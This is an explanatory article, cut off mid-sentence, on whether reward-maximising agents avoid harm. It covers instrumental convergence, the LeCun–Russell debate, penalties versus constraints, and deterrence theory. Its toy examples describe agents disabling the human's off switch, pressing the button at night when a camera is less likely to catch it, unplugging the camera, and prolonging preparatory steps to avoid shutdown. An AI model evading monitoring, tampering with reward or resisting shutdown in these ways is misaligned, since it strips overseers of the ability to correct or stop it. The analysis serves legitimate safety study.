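# Whether reward-maximising agents learn to avoid harm, and when instrumental convergence fails

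## Rewards, penalties and the claim that most goals share the same means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is only a number the agent receives at each step, and its training or planning is meant to make the total large. Developers use reinforcement learning to train board-game programs, steer robots and shape chatbots' answers.

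Two ideas about reward-maximising agents suggest different answers to whether they will avoid harm. The first, which is close to common sense, is that an agent will learn not to do damage if damage reduces its reward. The second is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to do the same few things to pursue them, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, and that this may harm people. Both ideas depend on the same calculation of which actions bring the agent the most reward.

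### States, actions and discounted reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the standard five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that assigns a single number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

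The agent acts by a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its aim, in the form that *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives, is a policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in a hundred steps counts for about 0.37 now. With γ at 0.9, it counts for about 0.00003. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes discounting as equivalent to a chance of 1−γ, at every step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward, so an agent with γ at 0.99 plans as if it had about a hundred steps to live on average.

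The reward function is part of the environment, and in the usual set-up a learning agent sees only the numbers the function outputs, not the function itself. The agent gets no rule against hurting people, so anything it learns about hurting people has to come from the low numbers it receives after certain steps.

An act can harm someone else or damage the agent itself, and either way it counts only through the rewards that follow. But the two don't start level. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with γ at 0.99, so that its whole future is worth 100. An act that destroys the agent wipes out that 100, and no designer had to write a penalty for it. An act that breaks somebody's wrist costs the agent nothing, unless the reward function mentions injuries or the injury changes what the agent can earn later. A change to the world that the reward function does not mention is a side effect, and harm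 to others is a side effect by default. (So is a dent in the agent's own casing, if the dent does not slow it down.)

### The best policy and the policy that training produces

Many disputes in this area come from confusing the optimal policy with the learned policy. The optimal policy is the rule for choosing actions that yields the highest expected total reward. The five parts of the decision process determine it, whether or not anyone can compute it. The learned policy is the rule that training produces. It can fall short of the optimal policy because training ended too soon, the agent never encountered some states, or its neural network is too small to represent the optimal policy.

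"A reward maximiser would disable its off switch" is a claim about an optimal policy in a particular environment. It applies to a trained robot only to the extent that training brought the robot's behaviour close to optimal in situations involving the switch, not just on average. A trained robot that leaves its switch alone does not refute the claim, since it may never have learned what the switch does.

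An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful, and training did not distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening boxes. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agents still skilfully collected keys, though most were now useless.

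An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else. The designers saw keys as instrumental, but the trained agent treated them much as if they were final. This was a toy environment, and it shows only that such a mismatch can happen, but that is reason enough not to infer an agent's final goal directly from its reward function. Saying that an agent has goals does not imply that it has feelings. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having goals if it consistently picks behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

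### Three reasons to spare the dog

Suppose a household robot earns a reward of 10 for each basket of laundry it carries from the bedroom to the washing machine. A dog is asleep in the corridor. The trip takes 10 steps if the robot drives over the dog's tail and 20 if it goes through the kitchen instead. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, a basket is worth about 9.0 through the corridor and 8.2 through the kitchen. If nothing else affects the reward, the optimal policy is to drive over the tail.

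Any of three changes would send the robot through the kitchen. The manufacturer could add a penalty of, say, 5 whenever the microphone picks up a yelp. Without a penalty, the owner could switch the robot off for the day when she hears the dog cry. If it still had baskets to carry, the robot would then avoid hurting the dog so that it could finish the laundry. Or training could have made the robot averse to touching animals, so that it avoids them whether or not this affects its reward. Not touching the dog would then be one of its final goals, or at least its policy would work as if it were.

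A visitor who watched these robots for a month could not tell them apart. Then circumstances change:

- The microphone breaks. A robot that avoided the dog only because of the penalty, and that plans with correct knowledge of its rewards, goes back to the corridor. If it is instead running a fixed policy from earlier training, it may keep to the kitchen out of something like habit.
- The owner goes on holiday. The robot that spared the dog in order to stay switched on no longer has a reason to.
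- Each basket becomes worth 100. Now the corridor brings about 86 even after the penalty, against 82 by the kitchen, and the penalty stops working although nobody has touched it.
- The family swaps the dog for a hairless cat. The averse robot has been reliable up to now, but if what it learned was to avoid brown furry shapes, it will make a careful detour round the hearthrug and hit the cat.

The last case is distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. This is the main worry about aversion, while the main worry about a penalty is that it applies only to what the sensors detect. A robot might roll onto the tail so slowly that the dog does not yelp. Ngo and colleagues argue more generally that when human supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they also reward the misbehaviour they miss, and that it is hard to tell from outside whether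 a policy has improved or just misbehaves more subtly.

The staircase at the end of the corridor raises the same questions about damage to the robot. The robot may keep away from the top step because falls carry a penalty, because a broken robot can't deliver more baskets, or because training gave it a tendency to avoid edges. If a robot that plans ahead is told it will be scrapped tonight, the second reason weakens, because a fall would only prevent the deliveries it could still make that afternoon.

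### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The robot that spares the dog in order to stay switched on is the most concerning, because the same goal can as easily give it a reason to be cruel as to be kind. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include improving oneself, protecting one's goals from modification, protecting oneself, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

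*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot that values nothing except winning chess games. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot rates a future in which someone unplugs it very low and acquires the subgoal of preventing that. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its goal gives murder a negative weight. More computing power would also help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

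Omohundro's chess robot is a special case because it has only one of the three reasons for avoiding harm. He assumes that it faces no penalty for harm and has no aversion to it, so it behaves well only when doing so helps it play chess. He is aware of this, and proposes restoring both penalty and aversion by including prosocial terms in the robot's goals, and adding laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

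The argument also needs a robot that can represent the plug and act on it. An ordinary chess program represents only board positions and can only make chess moves, none of which can protect a power cable. Omohundro's claim is about much more capable systems. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) said he expected such systems to behave like maximisers because other agents can exploit inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and pay for the petrol. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such flaws. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that this argument relies on a key assumption, that AIs will seek to restate their goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a single numerical score.

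Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the instrumental convergence thesis and stated it more carefully. He first argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a very capable agent might care only about the decimals of pi. Instrumental convergence then lets us predict something about an agent even when we don't know its final goals. He argued that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five such values and, for most of them, described when the reason to pursue them weakens or disappears.

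- Self-preservation: an agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around. It need not value its survival for its own sake. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one machine.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are: a future self with other goals will not work for the present ones. But an agent might change its goals so that partners can trust it, because others care what its goals are, because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be, or to save the cost of storing a goal it will almost never use.
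- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning makes for better decisions, though not for an agent with good advisers or high costs of thinking. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has fixed itself to a rock.
- Technological perfection: better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values. The gain has to exceed the cost of developing them, and an agent that discounts the future steeply may not bother.
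- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and time serve almost any project. An agent without cheap means of getting them may find the effort wasteful, and a latecomer may find that rivals hold everything already.

A modest final goal may not stop an agent from continuing to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then acquire more resources to keep checking that there are 32. Bostrom adds that this happens only if the extra checking has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do.

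Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. For many people, filing a tax return is a means to almost everything else they want, but no one has a drive to file one. The thesis is instead about what an agent has reason to do given its goals and situation, so it applies most directly to an optimal policy or a very capable planner. A learned policy may or may not act on such reasons. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom said how wide "a wide range" is, and later writers tried to prove theorems about it.

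### People as obstacles and as resources

Hurting people is not one of the five shared goals, but an agent pursuing those goals could still harm them. People are sometimes in the way, like the roboticist reaching for the plug, and they own or consist of things an agent could use. Bostrom notes in a footnote that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. On this argument, an agent could harm people without being hostile if it is indifferent to them and has a use for what they have.

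Bostrom allowed that designers might arrange matters so that an agent built to compute pi does best by promoting human welfare. The agent would behave well while that arrangement lasted. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would yield more decimals than cooperating, its conduct would take what he called a "sinister turn". The case is like that of the robot whose owner went on holiday, but with far more at stake, and it is why Bostrom warned against relying on instrumental reasons to keep a powerful agent safe.

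Others have concluded from the same premises that AI systems will behave ethically. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), Waser argued that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent systems must become ethical, and Hall expected powerful AIs to behave ethically because they would benefit from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that a rational agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking.

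That reply seems right, but it doesn't settle how often taking is the better option, which depends on the agent's strength. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, centres his analysis on this. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently defeat humanity is less likely to succeed than one that is sure of winning, so it also has less motive to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that victory is worth 100 to the AI, defeat 0 and peaceful cooperation 20. If it has a one-in-ten chance of winning, an attack is worth 10 and the AI should cooperate. If it has an even chance, an attack is worth 50, which is more than cooperation.

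## When a penalty makes avoiding harm the best policy

Shulman's imaginary AI leaves humanity alone when it expects to do worse by going to war. A designer can make harm a worse choice by attaching a penalty, a subtraction from reward, to the harmful act. In 2019 several well-known AI researchers argued in public about whether that would be enough to keep a capable machine safe. Much of their disagreement depends on quantities, but none of them gave numbers.

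### The coffee robot

The argument began with an opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019). LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Other researchers objected when LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

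The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee. The robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal policy must include pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

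He was right about this environment, except that "however small" holds only if pressing doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If the press delays the coffee by one step, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 1% of the coffee's value by pressing, so it won't press if the human has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it.

LeCun's main objection was that nobody would build such a thing. One would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he wrote, to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no "safeguard terms" in it, and he later compared this to leaving the brakes out of a car. He added that the robot's interest in its own survival ends once the coffee has arrived, and that engineers could add new terms to the objective whenever unforeseen bad behaviour turned up. In his view human societies already work like this. Laws add terms to people's objectives from outside,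 and people then acquire instrumental subgoals such as "don't steal" because they want to avoid punishment. He expected machines to be easier to govern than people, since engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. (Zador raised a different obstacle, that humans might retaliate, which would restrain the robot even without a penalty.)

Russell's robot has no penalty, and LeCun proposes adding one. That leaves open how large the penalty has to be and what should trigger it.

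### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.1. A robot that leaves the button alone expects 0.9, and a robot that presses it gets 1. If pressing carries a penalty L that the robot incurs with probability q, the expected value of pressing falls to 1 − qL, which is worse than 0.9 only if qL exceeds 0.1. If a sensor catches every press, a penalty slightly above 0.1 protects the human. If it catches half of them, the penalty has to be above 0.2. On these numbers, LeCun is right that a simple term in the objective is enough.

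Most useful robots make more than one delivery, though. Let this one earn 1 for each coffee, round after round, with the same risk of 0.1 each time, and let a single press remove the risk for good. A robot that presses earns 1 every round, which is worth 1/(1−γ) in total. A robot that never presses has a value V that satisfies V = 0.9(1 + γV), because it has to survive the round to collect the coffee and go on to the next. Pressing therefore gains

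$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{0.9}{1-0.9\gamma}$$

and qL has to exceed this amount.

| Discount factor γ | Value of pressing | Value of never pressing | qL must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as a single coffee) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.26 | 91.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.92 | 991 |

As the robot becomes more far-sighted, the value of pressing grows without limit, but the value of never pressing hardly grows, because the human will probably stop the robot within ten rounds or so. A penalty of 1 is ten times what is required for a single coffee, but about ninety times too low for an office robot with γ at 0.99. Even if the human had only a one in a thousand chance of stopping the robot each round, pressing would gain about 9.1 at that discount factor.

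The table also shows when LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee holds. Once a single-coffee robot has made its delivery, it gains nothing by pressing the button, and its owner can turn it off safely. But it would have pressed the button on the way to the kitchen, when doing so still gained it 0.1. A robot with a long list of errands never reaches the point LeCun describes, because it always has another coffee to deliver. The penalty needed to deter pressing depends on how much reward the robot still expects and how heavily it discounts that reward. With γ at 0.5, the robot behaves almost as if it had only a couple of coffees left, and a penalty of 0.4 is enough.

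A designer can avoid much of the problem by making the penalty recur, since the benefit of a press lasts as long as the human stays disabled. If the robot loses a fixed amount every round that the human remains disabled, and the sensor always works, the penalty has to exceed about 0.92 per round at γ = 0.99 to deter a press. It never has to exceed 1, whatever the discount factor, because a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for the coffee.

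Penalising damage to a robot can increase its incentive to disable the human. Suppose the manufacturer adds a penalty of 5 for any damage to the robot, to keep it away from the stairs, and the human stops the robot by knocking it over. In the single-coffee case, being stopped now means losing a coffee and incurring the penalty, a total loss of 6. Pressing the button to disable the human therefore gains the robot 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, six times the 0.1 it gained without the penalty.

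LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and asked what else could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. That may be true of animals and some trained agents, but it is false for an optimal policy, because a tenth of a unit of expected reward counts the same whatever its source. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his analogy to law, because "don't steal" is, by his own account, an instrumental subgoal.

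### Concealment, omissions and signs

The robot can often influence the probability of incurring the penalty, which we have so far treated as constant. Suppose the designer sets L at 200 for the robot with γ at 0.99, and a camera over the button catches every press by day. The expected penalty is then 200, well above the 91.7 needed to deter a press. At night the camera catches only two presses in five, so the expected penalty falls to 80 and the best policy is to press after dark. Before the designer added the penalty, the robot had no reason to act in secret. Now it would also gain by unplugging the camera, which is a form of reward tampering, or raising reward by changing how it is produced or delivered.

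The designer could raise L to 500, which makes the expected penalty at night 200. A large enough penalty works for any fixed chance of detection above zero, but it also increases the loss from false alarms. If the camera mistakes one ordinary delivery in a hundred for a press, a robot facing a penalty of 500 loses an average of 5 per delivery and earns 1, so its best policy is to stay in the cupboard.

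A penalty also doesn't deter harms the designer did not think of. A robot that loses 500 for pressing the button may still lock the human in the pantry, for which it loses nothing. In the 2019 thread, Richard Mallah supported Russell's side by arguing that there are too many caveats to write each one into the objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they have got it right. Russell compared such side effects to what economists call externalities. Some are easy enough to price, such as air pollution, which a government can measure and tax, but he thought it much harder to price the manipulation of people's preferences and beliefs.

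LeCun's remedy was to correct the objective when bad effects emerged. He cited his own employer, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took the same facts as evidence for his view, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. They disagreed about how bad the first instance of a new harm could be. LeCun's method always allows a first instance, which is tolerable for clickbait, but the coffee robot's first harmful act disables the person who would have corrected its objective.

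Yoshua Bengio worried that more capable agents would find it easier to exploit the gap between what the rules forbid and what the rule-makers intended, as powerful companies do when they act legally but immorally. They would also do more damage, leaving less time to react. Bengio favoured objectives that learn what counts as harm over a fixed list of rules. He suggested treating companies the same way, by fining them for hurting the common good even when no law forbids the act. But when LeCun proposed that equally capable AI systems could set the objectives, Bengio answered that such learned critics tend to be biased. A learned penalty covers more cases than a list of rules, but an optimiser can search for its mistakes too.

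Often a designer cannot measure a harm and instead penalises a sign of it, such as a dog's yelp. The best policy may then avoid only the sign. Similarly, if a designer rewards steps that usually lead to a good outcome, the best policy may take those steps without reaching the outcome. Even a slightly misplaced reward can lead to very bad behaviour.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a three-state environment in which this is false. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent's performance is its average reward per step, without discounting.

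With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full circuit lasts about 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the policy that always moves on averages about 0.19 per step, the best available. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, rewards the instrumental goal with +1 when its true reward is −1. An agent that stays there collects 1 per step under the designer's reward, compared with about 0.21 for making the circuit. The agent therefore learns to stay, and its true reward is −1 per step indefinitely, the lowest average any policy can get in this environment.

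Marklund and colleagues define the mistake more generally. Let r be the true reward and V* the relative value of each state, meaning how much better than average the agent's future looks from there if it acts optimally. A proxy reward r̂ (the one the agent actually maximises) conflates the two to degree β if, apart from shifting and scaling,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V^{*}$$

They prove that if β stays above any fixed positive level, the best policy for the proxy is the worst one for the true reward once M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 0.06 is enough. The instrumental goal has a very high value because of what comes after it, so even a small share of that value makes staying there attractive.

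Designers may do this without noticing, because they often learn reward functions from people's choices. Someone choosing between two possible next steps considers where each will lead. Marklund and colleagues show what happens when a common learning method assumes that these choices reflect only immediate reward. With enough data, the method recovers V* up to a constant, which is complete conflation. They point to agents that other researchers trained with learned rewards on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agents had to climb a ladder to get a key, but they stayed on the top rung.

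Marklund and colleagues' shutdown example is the closest to the coffee robot. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and the reward function gives it a small reward for each step towards doing so. An agent that finishes shutting down stops earning reward, so it may do better to keep taking preparatory steps and stay on. Marklund and colleagues describe this as self-preservation becoming an end in itself, but it still looks like a means, since the agent stays on to collect the reward for nearly shutting down. On either reading, the agent would resist shutdown because of a term that designers added to make shutdown easier.

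The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. They suggest the danger arises when an agent can't often return to the rewarding state but can linger in a poor state that leads to it. An agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a target learned to circle the target indefinitely without ever arriving. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell offered a partial remedy by showing how to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent loses for retreating what it gained for advancing, so riding in circles brings no net reward.

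### Limits instead of prices

A large enough reward outweighs any fixed penalty, as the laundry robot's more valuable baskets did. A hard limit is meant to prevent this. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. It has several reward functions r₀, r₁, …, rₙ, and the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(r_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}(r_i)\ge\theta_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n$$

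Here V^π(r) is the expected discounted total of r under policy π, r₀ is the reward for the task, and θᵢ is the lowest value of V^π(rᵢ) that the designer will accept. To limit harm, the designer can set r₁ to −1 for each harmful act and 0 otherwise. Setting θ₁ to 0 then forbids harmful acts, while setting it to −0.05 allows an expected discounted total of up to 0.05 of them.

A limit of zero presses stops the single-coffee robot from pressing the button whether the coffee is worth 1 or 1,000. A penalty of 0.2 no longer prevents pressing once the coffee is worth more than 2. With a limit of 0.05, the best policy is to press on one morning in twenty, chosen at random, because pressing always helps and the robot therefore uses its whole allowance. The limit applies to the expected total number of presses, so a designer who sets it at 0.05 permits these presses.

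No fixed penalty gives the robot that pattern. With a penalty below 0.1 it always presses, and above 0.1 it never does. At exactly 0.1 every frequency of pressing is equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose one in twenty. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that the best policy under a limit may have to be random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that isn't. So even with the correct exchange rate between reward and harm, the agent may settle on a policy that breaks the limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broader class of problems, including constrained ones, does not in general reduce to a reward function that stays the same over time.

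The same all-or-nothing switch can appear without randomness. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use an example with one variable x between 0 and π/2. The loss on the task is cos x, the harm is sin x, and the harm must not exceed a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the loss is about 0.87. Using a penalty instead means minimising cos x + c·sin x for some fixed coefficient c, and no value of c gives π/6. When c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the harm is at its maximum of 1. When c is above 1, it is at x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is at its highest.

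Trained agents sometimes behave in a similar way. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that learned to remove patterns in a game environment called SafeLife while facing a penalty for side effects. The size of the penalty made little difference up to a coefficient of about 0.35. Above that, performance fell quickly and side effects soon dropped almost to zero, because the agents gave up on the task. No setting in between led them to do the task safely. The trade-off was less abrupt in a task that involved creating patterns.

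Ramirez and colleagues also criticise penalties over accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient seems like routine tuning, even if it permits more harm, whereas raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement, and others can check whether the system meets it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit quantities that are matters of preference, and that a system that stays within a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data.

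These results matter less for the coffee robot, because some finite penalty produces exactly the same behaviour as the limit if the robot must never press and can earn reward without pressing. At γ = 0.99, any penalty above 91.7 is enough if it is certain to be applied. With a limit, the designer doesn't need to know this threshold. But if the robot can't eliminate the risk, and every trip through the kitchen carries a one-in-a-million chance of scalding somebody, a limit of zero scalds forbids making coffee, so the designer has to choose an acceptable rate.

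Training methods often enforce a limit by adjusting a penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of test environments in which simulated robots have to avoid clutter. OpenAI illustrated the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for trips and pays a fine for collisions. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving may be the best policy. In the constrained version, the developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. OpenAI found that this method worked surprisingly well compared with a more specialised one, although the hardest environments may have been too difficult for both.

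A limit doesn't prevent harms it doesn't cover, and it only partly helps with harms that go undetected. The robot under a limit of zero can still lock the human in the pantry. If the limit applies to recorded presses and the sensor catches half of them, an allowance of 0.05 permits one press in ten. An allowance of zero is stricter because it rules out every press that has any chance of being recorded, but it still permits a press that the robot is sure won't be.

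### What the comparison with law supports

LeCun's analogy with law has a well-developed theory behind it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. With p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, Y the proceeds and U the person's utility function, the offence is worth

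$$p\,U(Y-f)+(1-p)\,U(Y)$$

For a risk-neutral person, this reduces to Y − pf, which is the coffee robot's calculation with p in place of q and f in place of L. A reward maximiser is always risk-neutral about reward, because it maximises only the expected total. Becker's model therefore fits the robot better than most people, and it supports LeCun's claim that punishment can create a subgoal of not stealing. But that subgoal lasts only while pf is large enough. Becker argued that criminals need not differ from other people in their basic motivation, only in what they stand to gain and lose.

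People with experience of the courts commonly believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only for offenders who like risk. For risk-neutral offenders, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged while saving the state money on police, so the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. In theory, the same approach works for the robot. At γ = 0.99, catching one press in a thousand with a penalty of 92,000 deters it as well as catching every press with a penalty of 92. This assumes that the robot plans with correct knowledge of the penalty. A robot that learns by trial and error would press the button a thousand times, on average, before it first received the penalty.

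Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given what it costs to prevent them, and the answer is generally more than none. That is sensible for car theft, but not very reassuring for the kind of act Russell had in mind, from which humanity could not recover. Russell and LeCun both noticed that law works less well on the powerful. Russell said that fines can correct pollution unless the offender is too powerful, and thought fossil-fuel companies had shown this. LeCun counted governments and corporations among the super-human entities that people keep in line with laws, and conceded that this occasionally fails.

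The experiment in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) casts doubt on an even simpler assumption, that adding a penalty reduces the behaviour at all. It ran for twenty weeks in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at four, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four were controls. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

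| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, lateness doubled where parents were fined for it, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. Poor detection can't be the reason, since parents knew the staff would see them arrive late. The fine was small next to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

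The result comes from only ten centres in one city and should be confirmed elsewhere, but one attempt to do so failed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people recruited online and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced how late these people expected to be, as ordinary deterrence theory predicts. Their answers are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour, but they are some reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

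Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and their data don't show which is right. One is that the fine led parents to see the teacher's help as a service they were buying rather than a kindness they were imposing on. This can't happen to the coffee robot, because it never had a moral reluctance that a penalty could remove. It treats every penalty as a reduction in reward from the beginning, and if nothing else changes, a larger penalty never makes an optimal policy press more often.

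The other explanation works even if the parents had no moral qualms about being late. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they could not be sure what would happen if they were late too often. The centre might have expelled their child. When the fine was introduced, they concluded that it was the worst they had to fear, and they preferred paying it to leaving work on time. An agent that doesn't know its reward function in advance could draw the same conclusion. If a robot has avoided pressing the button because it might lose all its reward, it can learn from a penalty of 10 that it would lose only 10.

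## Reasons to avoid harm that need no penalty

The parents in Haifa had a reason to be punctual even without a fine, because they needed the day-care centre to take their child again the next morning. A reward maximiser can likewise lose reward by doing harm, even when its reward function has no term for harm. The victim may retaliate, a partner may stop helping, or the agent may destroy something it needs. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls side effects "blocking" when they stop an agent from doing its own task, as when a crop-spraying drone makes itself unable to fly. Blocking effects already reduce the agent's ordinary reward. How much other harms reduce it depends on what the agent still needs from the world and the people in it.

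### Retaliation and withdrawn help

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador objected to Russell's coffee robot example. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is a considerable risk because others will retaliate. He added that they might even build "protector robots" whose only purpose is to stop robots from killing humans.

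Suppose that after the robot presses the button, other people retaliate by destroying it with probability ρ before it delivers another coffee. With γ at 0.99, pressing is then worth 100(1 − ρ). If the human would otherwise switch the robot off with probability 0.1 each round, never pressing is worth 8.26, so retaliation deters the robot only if ρ is above about 0.92. If the human switches it off only once in a thousand rounds on average, never pressing is worth 90.9, and a ρ of about 0.09 is enough. Retaliation therefore deters the robot more easily when the human is unlikely to switch it off, because the robot then has more future reward to lose.

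Losing the human's help has a similar effect without any punishment. Suppose only the human can buy coffee beans. With a one-in-a-thousand risk of being switched off, the robot gains by pressing only if the cupboard holds enough beans for at least 239 rounds, but that threshold falls to nine rounds when the risk is one in ten.

The standard reply is that both reasons weaken as the agent grows stronger. A robot that can disarm the neighbours or hide the body faces a smaller ρ, and a robot that can order its own beans doesn't need the human. The robot also has a reason to become stronger. If the risk of being switched off is one in a thousand and ρ is 0.5, it does best to leave the human alone, which gives an expected reward of 90.9. If it could lower ρ to 0.05, pressing would be worth 95, so it would give up as much as 4.1 in reward to make that change. Zador's argument is therefore sound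 for a weak robot, but it can't be the reason a strong one behaves well.

Protector robots might keep ρ high even for a strong robot. LeCun thought a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue AI would always beat a more general one with similar computing resources. He compared these specialised machines to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Russell called Zador's proposal "frankly terrifying". Bengio took him to mean that the defenders would have weapons and could also have the wrong objectives. In that case, we would still need to explain why the defenders avoid harm.

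Zador also argued that the omnipotent robot would have infinitely many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch, so killing everyone would almost never be the best plan. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The number of alternatives also doesn't determine which one a maximiser picks. If putting up the force field delays every coffee by one step and pressing the button doesn't, the force field is worth 99 and the button 100.

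Nor does retaliation protect everybody. A dog can't organise a reprisal, and neither can a person who never finds out who hurt them.

### Keeping later tasks possible

A vase can't retaliate either, but a robot may avoid breaking one because it might need it later. Suppose the robot can gain 0.05 in reward by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. With probability 0.2, it will later get another task, worth 1, that requires the vase. Breaking the vase gains 0.05 but loses 0.2 in expected reward, so the best policy is to go round it.

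That calculation only works if the robot's objective includes the later task. Usually it doesn't, since the designer rewards the present task and the episode ends there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed adding a reward for remaining able to do tasks that might come later. In state s the agent receives an extra

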